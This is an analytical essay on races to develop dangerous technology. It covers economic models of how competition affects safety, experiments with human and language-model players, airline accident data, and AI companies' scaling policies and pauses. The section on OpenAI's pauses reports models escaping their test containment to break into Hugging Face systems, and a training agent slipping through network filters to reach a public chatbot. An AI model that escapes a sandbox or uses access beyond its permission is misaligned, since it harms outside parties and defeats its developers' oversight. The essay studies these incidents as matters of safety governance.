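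Suppose instead that a team taking every precaution still had a 10% chance of causing a disaster. This would reduce the value of every possible win by the same proportion, so the teams would choose the same safety levels as before. With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, the risk would be 10% for a lone team, 55% for two teams and 82% for five. The lone team would still be much safer, but that would be a poor reason to let it go ahead with a 10% chance of catastrophe. We can use the model to compare ways of organising a race, but not to decide whether anyone should enter it.

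### Knowing how close the others are

In the third version of the model, every team knows every team's capability. The most capable team wins, but how careful it can be depends on its lead over the second-best team. If the lead is at least *e*, the winner takes full precautions. Otherwise, its safety level is the lead divided by *e*. The lead tends to be smaller when there are more teams, averaging a third of µ with two teams and a sixth of µ with five.

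These are the chances of a disaster under each assumption about what the teams know, worked out from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| µ | *e* | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
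| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 22% |

Armstrong and colleagues drew the surprising conclusion that information makes the race more dangerous. Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. But they also noticed that sharing everything can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability, as in the two middle rows. In the last row, sharing everything is more dangerous, because five teams that would mostly have been careful knowing only their own capability become much less careful when they can see how close their rivals are.

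Luck plays no part in any of this, since the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add it to a race between two states. If one state's score is ahead by some amount, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is zero, the winner is decided by a coin toss. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 60% of the time if *m* is 2 and 77% of the time if *m* is 6. As *m* grows without limit, the better score becomes certain to win, which is the original model.

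Luck usually makes the race safer because cutting corners does less to improve a state's chance of winning. For two states that know nothing about capability, with µ and *e* both equal to 1, the risk falls from 50% in the original model to 35% when *m* is 6. When *m* is 2, both states take full precautions, so a contest for a very large prize can be fairly safe if nobody knows how to win it.

Luck also changes the result about information. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart, which gives the one behind little reason to gamble. Or they may find that they are nearly level, and both cut their precautions to get in front. In a very decisive race between bitter rivals, the danger from close contests can outweigh the benefit of discouraging weak competitors. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public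 knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above about 6, and safer when it is below.

Luck has different effects in the two cases because the danger comes from different states. If capabilities are public, most of the danger comes from states that are almost level, where a small cut in safety could decide the race. A little luck makes such a cut much less useful, so both states quickly become more careful. If capabilities are private, most of the danger comes from weak states that suspect they are behind. A modest amount of luck hardly changes their position, so they keep taking risks.

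Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 Washington learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had 40. Credible information about the Soviet numbers might have slowed this race. Sputnik, launched the same month as Khrushchev's boast, instead sped up the race in space by showing publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. The United States rushed to launch its own satellite, failing in December 1957 and succeeding in January 1958.

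These cases fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. Emery-Xu and colleagues use one example for each combination of public or private information and a large or small gap, and other cases might not fit as well. The missile and satellite races also show states hurrying or building more, which is not quite the same as neglecting safety.

It isn't obvious how decisive the development of a new technology will be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be low early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the technology is a version of an existing one. On that view, an incremental industry would often have decisive contests, because firms know how to turn effort into a slightly better product. But each contest would matter less. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that states building the next fighter aircraft are unlikely to take great risks to finish first, because they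 lose so little by coming second. Small steps could therefore raise *m* and lower *e*, and we can't tell from the model alone which effect would be larger in practice.

They also drop the original model's assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Real developers run tests along the way, so one that eventually loses can still have an accident. If the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, each state gets only part of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less care. In the original case with two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, this raises the risk from 50% to 75%. Emery-Xu and colleagues don't extend this to three or more states, but adding developers would presumably raise the risk further, since each would be responsible for a smaller share of everyone's safety.

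### People playing a race

All of this assumes that developers calculate their best response and follow it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed the choices of 338 players in 172 pairs.

Each player represented a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Players also earned a few points each round, and always earned 1.4 more if they chose unsafe development.

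A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had made the unsafe choice, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, under the 90% maximum, a winner who had made the unsafe choice in half the rounds had a 45% chance of losing everything.

In a nine-round race under the 90% maximum, two players who are always safe earn 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect only about 7 each. But if one player goes unsafe just once while the other stays safe, that player wins by half a step and can expect about 99 points, allowing for the 10% chance of a setback. The temptation to go unsafe is therefore large, though most of the gain comes from the first unsafe move. Under the 10% maximum there is hardly a dilemma, since two players who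 are always unsafe do slightly better than two who are always safe.

From the second round on, players went unsafe 64% of the time under the 10% maximum and 56% of the time under both the 60% and 90% maximums. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be safer under the 90% maximum than under the 60% maximum, but they found no difference. They had also expected players' attitudes to risk to affect how often they went unsafe, but players' choices in a separate gambling task did not predict this.

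Even the difference between the 10% group and the others is uncertain. The researchers added that group after seeing the first results. About 70% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

Players seemed to react to each other. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. That would raise a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to about 70%. This fits the idea that one reckless competitor can make the rest reckless. But players in the same pair share a history, and some pairs may have been less careful than others throughout. An analysis that allowed for this found a relationship less than half as strong, which just missed the usual standard for statistical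 significance.

The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development, as the paper's title claims, is weaker. In the simplest analysis that included the players' positions, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose the unsafe option. Players who were ahead made safer choices only when both players had been safe in the previous round, and this result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

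A player who was behind might also have gone unsafe for the simpler reason that losers never suffered a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the extra 1.4 points a round at no risk. A real developer that causes a catastrophe suffers from it even if it is losing the race. Theory doesn't always predict that the laggard will gamble, either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, a laggard that is not very capable, or whose rivalry with the leader is only moderate, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

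Every race in the experiment had exactly two players. Without solo players or larger groups for comparison, the experiment can't show whether competition made people less safe, or whether more competitors would have. According to Fernández Domingos and Han, people in earlier tournament experiments often took more risk when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the reward. Adding competitors makes each one less likely to win, so this gives some indirect support to Armstrong and colleagues. But people in those tournaments were gambling with their own scores, which is different from endangering others.

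### Language models with more rivals

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, did vary the number of competitors in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), but their players were language models. They extended the same game to as many as five companies, and in each race copies of one model played against each other.

With two players, the models behaved very differently. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33%, and three Google Gemini models between 73% and 83%. People in the earlier experiment chose it 56% of the time. They barely responded to the maximum risk, whereas Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option almost every time when that risk was low and almost never when it was high.

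Pham and colleagues then ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using two small OpenAI models. Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of players grew. GPT-5-nano acted unsafely 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time.

The large gap between these figures and the two-player races, in which GPT-5.4-nano went unsafe about 55% of the time, may not be due to the third competitor. The prompts and payoffs were also different, and the researchers did not run a matching set of two-player races. When everybody is safe, each company earns 1 point a round with two players and nothing with four, and loses 0.2 points with five. A model that becomes less careful in a larger group might be reacting to the lower income from safe development rather than to the number of rivals. The sample was also small, with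 ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size.

Changing a few words in the prompt affected the models' choices much more than changing the number of players did. Pham and colleagues varied the description of the company's executive from very cautious to fond of taking risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the least cautious raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4-nano, the increase was 98 points, while the difference between group sizes was about three points.

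The models may not have understood the game, either. Pham and colleagues tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and worked out expected payoffs only 17% of the time. They didn't report the same test for the models that played in larger groups. The study is a good reason not to treat language models as stand-ins for companies or people, but it provides little evidence about whether a fifth AI company would make the other four less careful.

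### Airlines and their profits

The evidence on competition in established industries is less clear. Airlines are useful to study because they operate many flights and their accidents are hard to hide. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 to see whether less profitable ones had more accidents.

She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin made her less likely to mistake an accident's effect on profits for its cause. She also allowed for flight length, the airline's experience, international and Alaskan flying, and changes that affected all airlines, such as better technology.

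A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with about 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but the relationship was stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. This makes it less likely that the relationship arose only because some airlines had good managers who both made money and prevented accidents.

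The link was strongest among small airlines, where the same rise in margin went with roughly 15% to 20% fewer accidents. Rose found no clear effect among the largest airlines. She suggests that these airlines may find it easier to borrow for maintenance and training in a bad year, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the government's safety regulator, may watch them more closely.

The study tests the effect of financial pressure, and only indirectly that of competition. Competition can reduce an airline's profits, but so can expensive fuel, a recession or a strike, and an airline with many rivals may still be very profitable. The study does support one step in the argument against competition, that a company short of money may spend less on safety. A state project whose budget had been cut could do the same.

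The deregulation of American airlines provides a closer test. Until 1978, the government controlled fares and decided which airlines could fly where. As Rose explains in *Fear of Flying*, airlines that couldn't compete on price competed on service instead. When Congress ended these controls, people worried that cheaper tickets would come at the expense of safety, which passengers can't easily see. New airlines entered and fares became competitive, but Rose's 1990 study found no increase in accident risk after 1978. However, her sample left out the small commuter airlines, which took over many of the less busy routes.

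Congress had removed the limits on fares and routes, but the FAA kept its safety rules, which applied to every airline. An airline could also introduce a new route a month after its rival and still make money from it, so *e* was low, and a crash hurt the airline responsible more than it hurt its competitors. The years after 1978 therefore show that a safety regulator can keep an industry safe while price competition increases. They don't show what the same airlines would have done without the FAA, or in a market where only the first airline could stay in business.

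## Can competitors stop when the danger becomes clear?

In most of the models so far, developers choose a speed or a level of care and keep to it, but real developers can change their minds as they see the danger grow. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask how far two competing firms would take a dangerous technology if each could stop at any moment. The results are more hopeful than the title suggests, but they depend heavily on what the firms can see of each other and how much trust there is between them.

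### Where two rivals would stop

Both firms in the model improve their technology at the same steady pace until they stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. It keeps earning money from what it has already built, though it earns less if its rival goes on improving. The hazard depends on the more advanced technology, and a catastrophe ends both firms' profits for good. Once both have stopped, the hazard disappears, because developing the technology is dangerous but using it is not.

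A firm deciding whether to carry on compares how much another year of development would raise all its future profits with the hazard, which is the yearly risk of losing them all. If another year would raise those profits by 10% and the hazard is 5%, the firm does better by carrying on. If the hazard is 15%, it would rather stop, as long as its rival stops too.

Here is an example with invented numbers, in a form that Fudenberg and Koh also use. If a firm has developed its technology for *x* years and its rival for *y* years, its yearly profit is proportional to

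exp(0.1*x*) × exp(0.2*x*)/(exp(0.2*x*) + exp(0.2*y*))

The term before the multiplication sign is the value of the firm's product, which grows by about 10% a year. The fraction is the firm's market share. When the firms are level, a firm that improves while its rival stands still also gains market share, which raises its profits by another 10% a year. The hazard starts at 1% a year and doubles every year.

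After 4.3 years the hazard reaches 20%. From then on, continuing isn't worth the risk to either firm, even if its rival stands still. A rival that kept improving would take back some of the gain, making it even less worthwhile to continue. So both firms want the race to end. Suppose A stops first and B sees this at once. Continuing isn't worth the risk to B even with A standing still, so B stops too. A can work this out in advance, so it can safely stop first. The same reasoning applies to more than two firms, because the last one still going would stop, which makes it safe for the one before it to stop, and so on.

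Fudenberg and Koh also show that the technology gets at least as far as it would under a monopolist, by which they mean a firm whose rival never got past the starting point. The monopolist already has more than half the market, so it has fewer customers left to win. In the example, it stops after 4.0 years. In a race, the last firm still developing faces a rival at least as advanced as the monopolist's, so it has at least as much reason to continue. The two firms wouldn't stop together earlier than the monopolist would, because each would do better by continuing a little longer after the other stopped.

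With the numbers above, both firms stop at 4.3 years. If a small technical advantage won many more customers, one firm might instead stop early and accept second place, while the other continued longer but still stopped before the upper limit.

A merged project with no rival would stop sooner. It would have the whole market whether or not it continued, so further development would raise its profits by only 10% a year.

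| Who is developing | Hazard when they stop, % a year | Years of development | Chance of a catastrophe by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project with no rival | 10 | 3.3 | 12% |
| One firm whose rival is stuck at the start | 16 | 4.0 | 20% |
| Two level firms that see each other stop | 20 | 4.3 | 24% |
| The same two firms, stopping a year late | 40 | 5.3 | 43% |

Competition doubles the risk of catastrophe here but doesn't make catastrophe certain. Even the single project accepts a 12% chance of it, because the project doesn't bear the harm to outsiders.

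The example also assumes that both firms know how large the hazard is. Firms may judge the same danger differently, and in this model the less worried one decides how far the technology goes. Suppose B thinks the hazard is half its true size. If A stops at 4.3 years, B continues alone for most of another year, and the total chance of a catastrophe rises to about 41%.

### When a stop takes time to notice

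A company could stop training its most advanced models without its competitors finding out for months. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also consider firms that learn only after a random delay that a rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses customers, and the hazard continues because its rival is still developing.

If the delay is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping while the other continues, so racing until the catastrophe arrives is a Nash equilibrium. The catastrophe isn't inevitable, because there are also equilibria in which both firms stop.

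In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard is a steady 100% a year (reading the rates as annual), which means a 63% chance of catastrophe within a year. Racing forever can then sustain itself only if a firm's rival would take more than 15 years on average to notice that the firm had stopped. With a 15-year average, the rival has only about a 6% chance of noticing before the catastrophe. That chance is just enough to make stopping worthwhile, because if the rival does notice, both firms are safe, and in this example safety is worth about eight and a half times as much to a firm as continuing to race.

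A less dangerous technology is harder to stop. If the hazard is 60% a year and everything else stays the same, the limit on the average delay falls from 15 years to seven, because racing is not as bad an option. The firms in Choi and colleagues' model were also most likely to rush when the danger looked modest.

When firms quickly notice that a rival has stopped, the race ends, but each firm would rather stop second. A firm that waits for proof keeps improving its product in the meantime, and loses nothing if the rival is still racing. Economists call this a war of attrition. It can't last long if detection is fast, because the firm that stops second gains only the extra profit from a short delay, while every month of waiting exposes both firms to the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh show that with fast enough detection, the firms pass the upper limit by an amount of the same order as the average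 delay. In the invented example, stopping three months late raises the chance of a catastrophe from 24% to 28%.

### A rival that may never stop

Trust matters as well as visibility. A firm might never stop, either because it doesn't believe in the danger or because its leaders have staked everything on success. Fudenberg and Koh call such a firm "crazy", but their results depend only on its behaviour, not its reasons.

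In their example with the 100% hazard, if a stop takes two years on average to notice, the outcome depends on the probability each firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop. Below about 9%, every equilibrium ends in catastrophe. Between 9% and 17%, two willing firms might stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 17%, a willing firm that expects its rival not to stop first does better by stopping first itself. If each firm gives the other a 50% chance of being willing, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most 4.4%.

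Those thresholds are low because racing is nearly worthless at such a high hazard. At a hazard of 60% a year, each firm would have to see at least a 38% chance that its rival was willing to stop. If the rival is unwilling, it will carry on even if the other firm stops.

Slightly better monitoring can make it harder for competing firms to stop. Two firms can agree to stop on a set date, or one can stop first and wait for the other to notice. Faster detection helps a firm that goes first, because it waits less time for a response. But it also tempts a firm that has agreed on a date to carry on a little longer and check that its rival has really stopped. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to notice, the firms can still stop on an agreed date, because checking would take too long. If it takes between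 seven months and 2.3 years, checking is quick enough to ruin the agreement, but going first is still too risky. Below seven months, going first becomes worthwhile. Better monitoring makes stopping harder only over a narrow range of trust.

### One lab out of three

Gan's model of the takeoff period gives more pessimistic results for the first lab to cut back. In the baseline, three racing labs each spend half their computing power on capability research, and the chance of a catastrophe is 75%. Gan then holds one lab to a lower share and lets the other two respond.

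| Research share of the restrained lab | Response of its two rivals | Chance of a catastrophe | Chance if all three adopted the lower share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% (the best common rule) | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Even a lab that nearly gives up capability research achieves only 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring, and most of that comes from its own withdrawal. If the rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have fallen from 75% to about 61%, because Gan assumes that each lab contributes a third of the hazard. The rivals' slowing down lowers the risk by only another four points. If the danger came entirely from the most advanced system, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, one lab's withdrawal would not remove a third of it.

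When one lab slows down, its rivals may slow down too, or they may speed up. They become more likely to win the prize, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But a head start changes a lab's chances most when those chances are close to one half, so a lab whose chances rise from a third towards a half also gains more by hurrying. With three labs, slight restraint by one makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times as much as each lab's continuing business, and speed up if it is worth less.

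Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. According to UChicago Harris, competitors in their model respond to a convincing commitment to caution by slowing down too, and everyone can end up better off. The results differ because the models represent the prize and the danger differently, and the difference matters a great deal to a company considering whether to be the first to commit to caution.

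The labs in Gan's model also choose one research share and keep it for the whole period, so they can't promise to stop if a rival stops, or to resume if it doesn't. A lab that restrains itself has to rely on its rivals' immediate interests. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to what they see, which is why one firm's decision to stop can end the race.

### What the AI companies have said

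At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. "I think so," he replied. Fudenberg and Koh quote this alongside Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saying he "would prefer that". According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, Amodei was agreeing with Hassabis's milder suggestion, made on another panel, that a slightly slower pace might be good. He added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

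Both statements are consistent with each firm wanting to stop only if the other does. But an executive gives up nothing by offering a pause that depends on everybody else, and one who never expected to have to keep the promise could say the same thing. Employees of several rival companies made a more practical request in July 2026, when they signed a statement calling on Washington to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, as Fortune (2026) reported. In September, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

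The companies' written policies also refer to rivals. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. But it lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that relaxing the safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI said it would keep using and revising the *Preparedness Framework*.

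The argument for this clause is that one company's precautions do little good if a rival has already released the danger. That makes sense for a product anyone can buy, but less sense for a danger that arises in a company's own laboratory, because a second careless developer adds a second source of accidents. If several companies had a clause like this, their precautions could also decline, with each company staying only slightly more careful than the worst of the others. The clause also covers only what OpenAI may do if a rival continues, whereas a promise to stop if a rival stopped would do more to help that rival stop first.

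Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has also come to depend more on what competitors do. Earlier versions said that the company would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place, though a footnote allowed it to lower them if a competitor went ahead without any. The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, because Anthropic reasoned that a lone pause could let the least careful developers set the pace. It kept a promise to delay development if Anthropic was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. A leader can delay more easily, but in a close race no company may be sure that it is leading, and the promise would then not require Anthropic to delay.

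In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years. Keeping the promise would turn a race into something like a single project just when racing was most dangerous. But OpenAI would have to decide that a rival was both ahead and trustworthy, and it has a strong interest in concluding otherwise.

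### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has stopped some of its work twice without waiting for its competitors. In July 2026, during testing, its models got out of the closed environment meant to contain them and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks that could execute code or reach the internet. It also had early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the Critical level in hacking. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

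OpenAI used the time to strengthen the barriers around its research systems and extend its automatic monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. But its restraint had limits, and by 11 September it had released Astra. Siddiqui reported that demand for it was so heavy that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

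The next pause followed a smaller failure on 20 September, when an agent in training that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, with the live internet blocked, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

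So a company in a close race can stop at least briefly, even though it expects to lose ground. OpenAI later said the pause hurt its competitive position, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). By Gan's baseline estimate, a month's delay reduces what one of three racing labs stands to gain by about 2.75%, so 11 days would reduce it by about 1%. A company might well accept that loss to fix a fault that could bring lawsuits or new regulation, even if it cared only about profit. It would lose far more by stopping for years because the technology itself had become too dangerous, and no leading developer has done that.

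The pauses also gave rivals little chance to respond. When OpenAI announced the two-week pause in August, it described the pause in the past tense. The September pause became public only a few days before it ended. Both pauses were also temporary, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms stop for good. A company that can resume takes less risk by going first, because it can start again if nobody follows. But its rivals have to worry that it will resume in secret, a problem Fudenberg and Koh leave to later work.

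### Would a single project stop sooner?

In the invented example, a project with no rival stops a year earlier than two competing firms, because it doesn't have to wait for anyone else or wonder whether they have really stopped. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 24% to 12%. But if the project thinks the hazard is half its true size, it carries on for 4.3 years and runs the same 24% risk as two firms that judge the hazard correctly. If it thinks the hazard is a quarter of its true size, it carries on for 5.3 years and the risk rises to 43%.

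The more firms compete, the more likely it is that at least one will be badly wrong about the danger. If each developer has a one in five chance of seriously underestimating the hazard, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so rises from 20% with one developer to 67% with five. This favours a single project if an overconfident developer is free to carry on alone, but several developers if the others can point out the mistake and somebody has the power to stop the developer making it. A single project may have no outside critics. The people who judged whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, for example, all worked for the project that was preparing to test one.

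A dedicated project may also have less to lose by carrying on. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model stop partly to protect the profits from what they have already built, but a project with nothing to sell until it finishes has no such profits. If its leaders care only about whether it succeeds, they gain nothing by stopping early, so they will carry on however large the hazard is. A government has other things to lose, including the lives of its citizens, but to stop the project it would have to overrule an organisation it set up to reach the goal. Los Alamos kept working after its leaders knew that Germany had no bomb, while OpenAI paused with several rivals close behind it. These two cases are too different to settle the question, but they show that having no rival is neither necessary nor sufficient for stopping.

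It may help if someone has to justify continuing, and not only stopping. During its September pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Manhattan Project seems to have had no point at which someone had to justify continuing. A state project could adopt this rule as easily as a company could, but an outside reviewer would probably find it harder to refuse permission to a secret, government-backed project.

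A national project could still have a foreign rival, and Fudenberg and Koh note that their model may apply to countries as well as firms. Military secrecy would make it harder for each country to see whether the other had stopped, and each might doubt that the other was willing to stop. The project would also answer to political leaders who may not want it to stop. In September 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that President Trump had agreed with President Xi to share information about the dangers of AI. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay ahead.

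## When do small steps make a technology safer?

A developer that discovers a danger early may be able to fix it without stopping altogether. This is the main safety argument for an incremental industry. Its products go wrong while they are still weak, and the developers learn from that before they build anything stronger. For the argument to work, four things have to be true:

1. Early versions fail in ways that society can survive.
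2. People notice the failures, and the news reaches everyone who needs it.
3. The lessons still apply to later, more powerful versions.
4. Developers have time to apply the lessons before those versions arrive.

Small steps may give little protection if even one of these conditions is false. None of them requires several developers, since a single project can also work in steps, as Apollo did. Rival companies have more customers and critics to notice faults, but competition may also leave them less time to correct those faults.

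### Learning from crashes

Commercial aviation meets these conditions better than almost any other dangerous technology. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline Safety*, compared the number of passengers killed worldwide with the number who boarded. One passenger died for every 350,000 boardings from 1968 to 1977, one for every 1.3 million from 1988 to 1997, and one for every 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. The death rate per boarding fell almost fortyfold in about fifty years.

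Crashes of the British Comet, the first jet airliner, led to improvements in later jets. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators put another Comet's cabin in a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the metal tore near the corner of an opening. Britain held a public inquiry, and the makers of later jets designed their cabins to stop such cracks from spreading. The crashes were terrible for the people on board, but manufacturers and regulators could still learn from them, and the lessons applied to larger aircraft because metal fatigue works the same way in them.

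People who could learn from a failure don't always hear about it. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain about six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines, much as the warning from the Davis-Besse reactor never reached Three Mile Island. In 1976 the US government started a confidential system, run by NASA, for pilots to report such mistakes.

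Even in aviation, there may be too little time to fix a fault before it causes another accident. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 after faulty sensor readings led its software to push the nose down, killing 189 people. The FAA estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and less than five months later a second crash killed 157 people. Boeing had developed the MAX in a hurry because Airbus was already selling a more efficient rival.

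### A bomb with no weak version

Developers could not start with a weak atomic bomb and strengthen it in small steps. In a small lump of uranium, most of the neutrons released when a nucleus splits escape before they can split another. A critical mass is the amount at which each split causes, on average, one more, which is about 50 kilograms for a bare sphere of uranium-235.

Half the uranium needed for a bomb makes a warm lump of metal rather than a weaker bomb, because the chain reaction dies out. In a lump that is slightly too small, each atom that splits might cause only 0.9 more to split on average. One split then leads to about ten in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). If each split instead causes two more, 80 rounds of doubling split about half a kilogram of uranium in less than a millionth of a second, releasing as much energy as roughly 8,000 tons of TNT.

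The Manhattan Project took some small steps. Enrico Fermi's team ran a controlled chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, and in May 1945 the Trinity team blew up about 100 tons of ordinary explosive to check its instruments. These steps taught the physicists a lot about neutrons and measurement, but they couldn't show whether an atomic explosion would ignite the air, so the physicists had to trust their calculations on that question. Designers later built very small atomic bombs, but only because they knew more by then.

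Lessons from one bomb did not always apply to the next. The first full-scale hydrogen device, in 1952, burned liquid deuterium, so its test could not have revealed the mistake about lithium that led designers to underestimate the 1954 explosion nearly threefold.

### Waiting to find out

People in aviation learned from things going wrong, but a society may also have to decide how widely to use a technology that might go wrong but hasn't yet. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster. If it does, every sector should go back to the old technology, but some would be unable to. The damage would vary by sector and grow with the technology's power.

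In one worked example, there is a 20% chance that the technology will cause a disaster. If it does, the disaster happens after 20 years on average, and each sector using the technology has a 50% chance of being unable to stop using it. The lasting damage would be between one and five times the sector's output. The estimated chance of a disaster falls with each year that passes without one, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40.

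A sector should switch once the extra output from the new technology exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. At the start, the chance that a disaster strikes and traps a given sector is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5% a year. Even the least harmful sector should wait, because the loss would be permanent. The dates below follow from Acemoglu and Lensman's formula and numbers, with the old technology improving by 2% a year. In the last column, firms count only the square root of the damage they would cause, so damage of five times a sector's output counts as about 2.2 times.

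| Yearly improvement of the new technology | Least harmful sector should switch | Most harmful sector should switch | Firms in the most harmful sector would switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | Year 18 | Year 43 | Year 31 |
| 3.8% | Year 9 | Year 59 | Year 40 |

The most harmful sector should wait longer for the technology that improves faster, because the damage grows with the technology. If that sector got stuck with the technology at the start, the loss in today's terms would be about 340 times its yearly output for the slower technology and about 2,050 times for the faster one. The second figure is so large mainly because the example discounts the future at 4% a year, barely more than the 3.8% growth, so damage centuries away still counts heavily. The order in which sectors switch is more believable than the exact dates.

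Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports gradual adoption, but for a different reason from the aviation record. In the model, people learn about the danger as time passes, however few sectors use the technology, so going slowly limits how much of the economy could be stuck with the technology after a disaster. *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) considers what happens if people can learn about the harms only by using the technology. Faster adoption is then generally better, especially if users can easily go back, because it reveals the harms sooner. An AI company that defends early release as a way of learning is relying on Gans's assumption. If Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption is closer to the truth, the company has a reason to hold back.

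### Testing, or letting a rival go first

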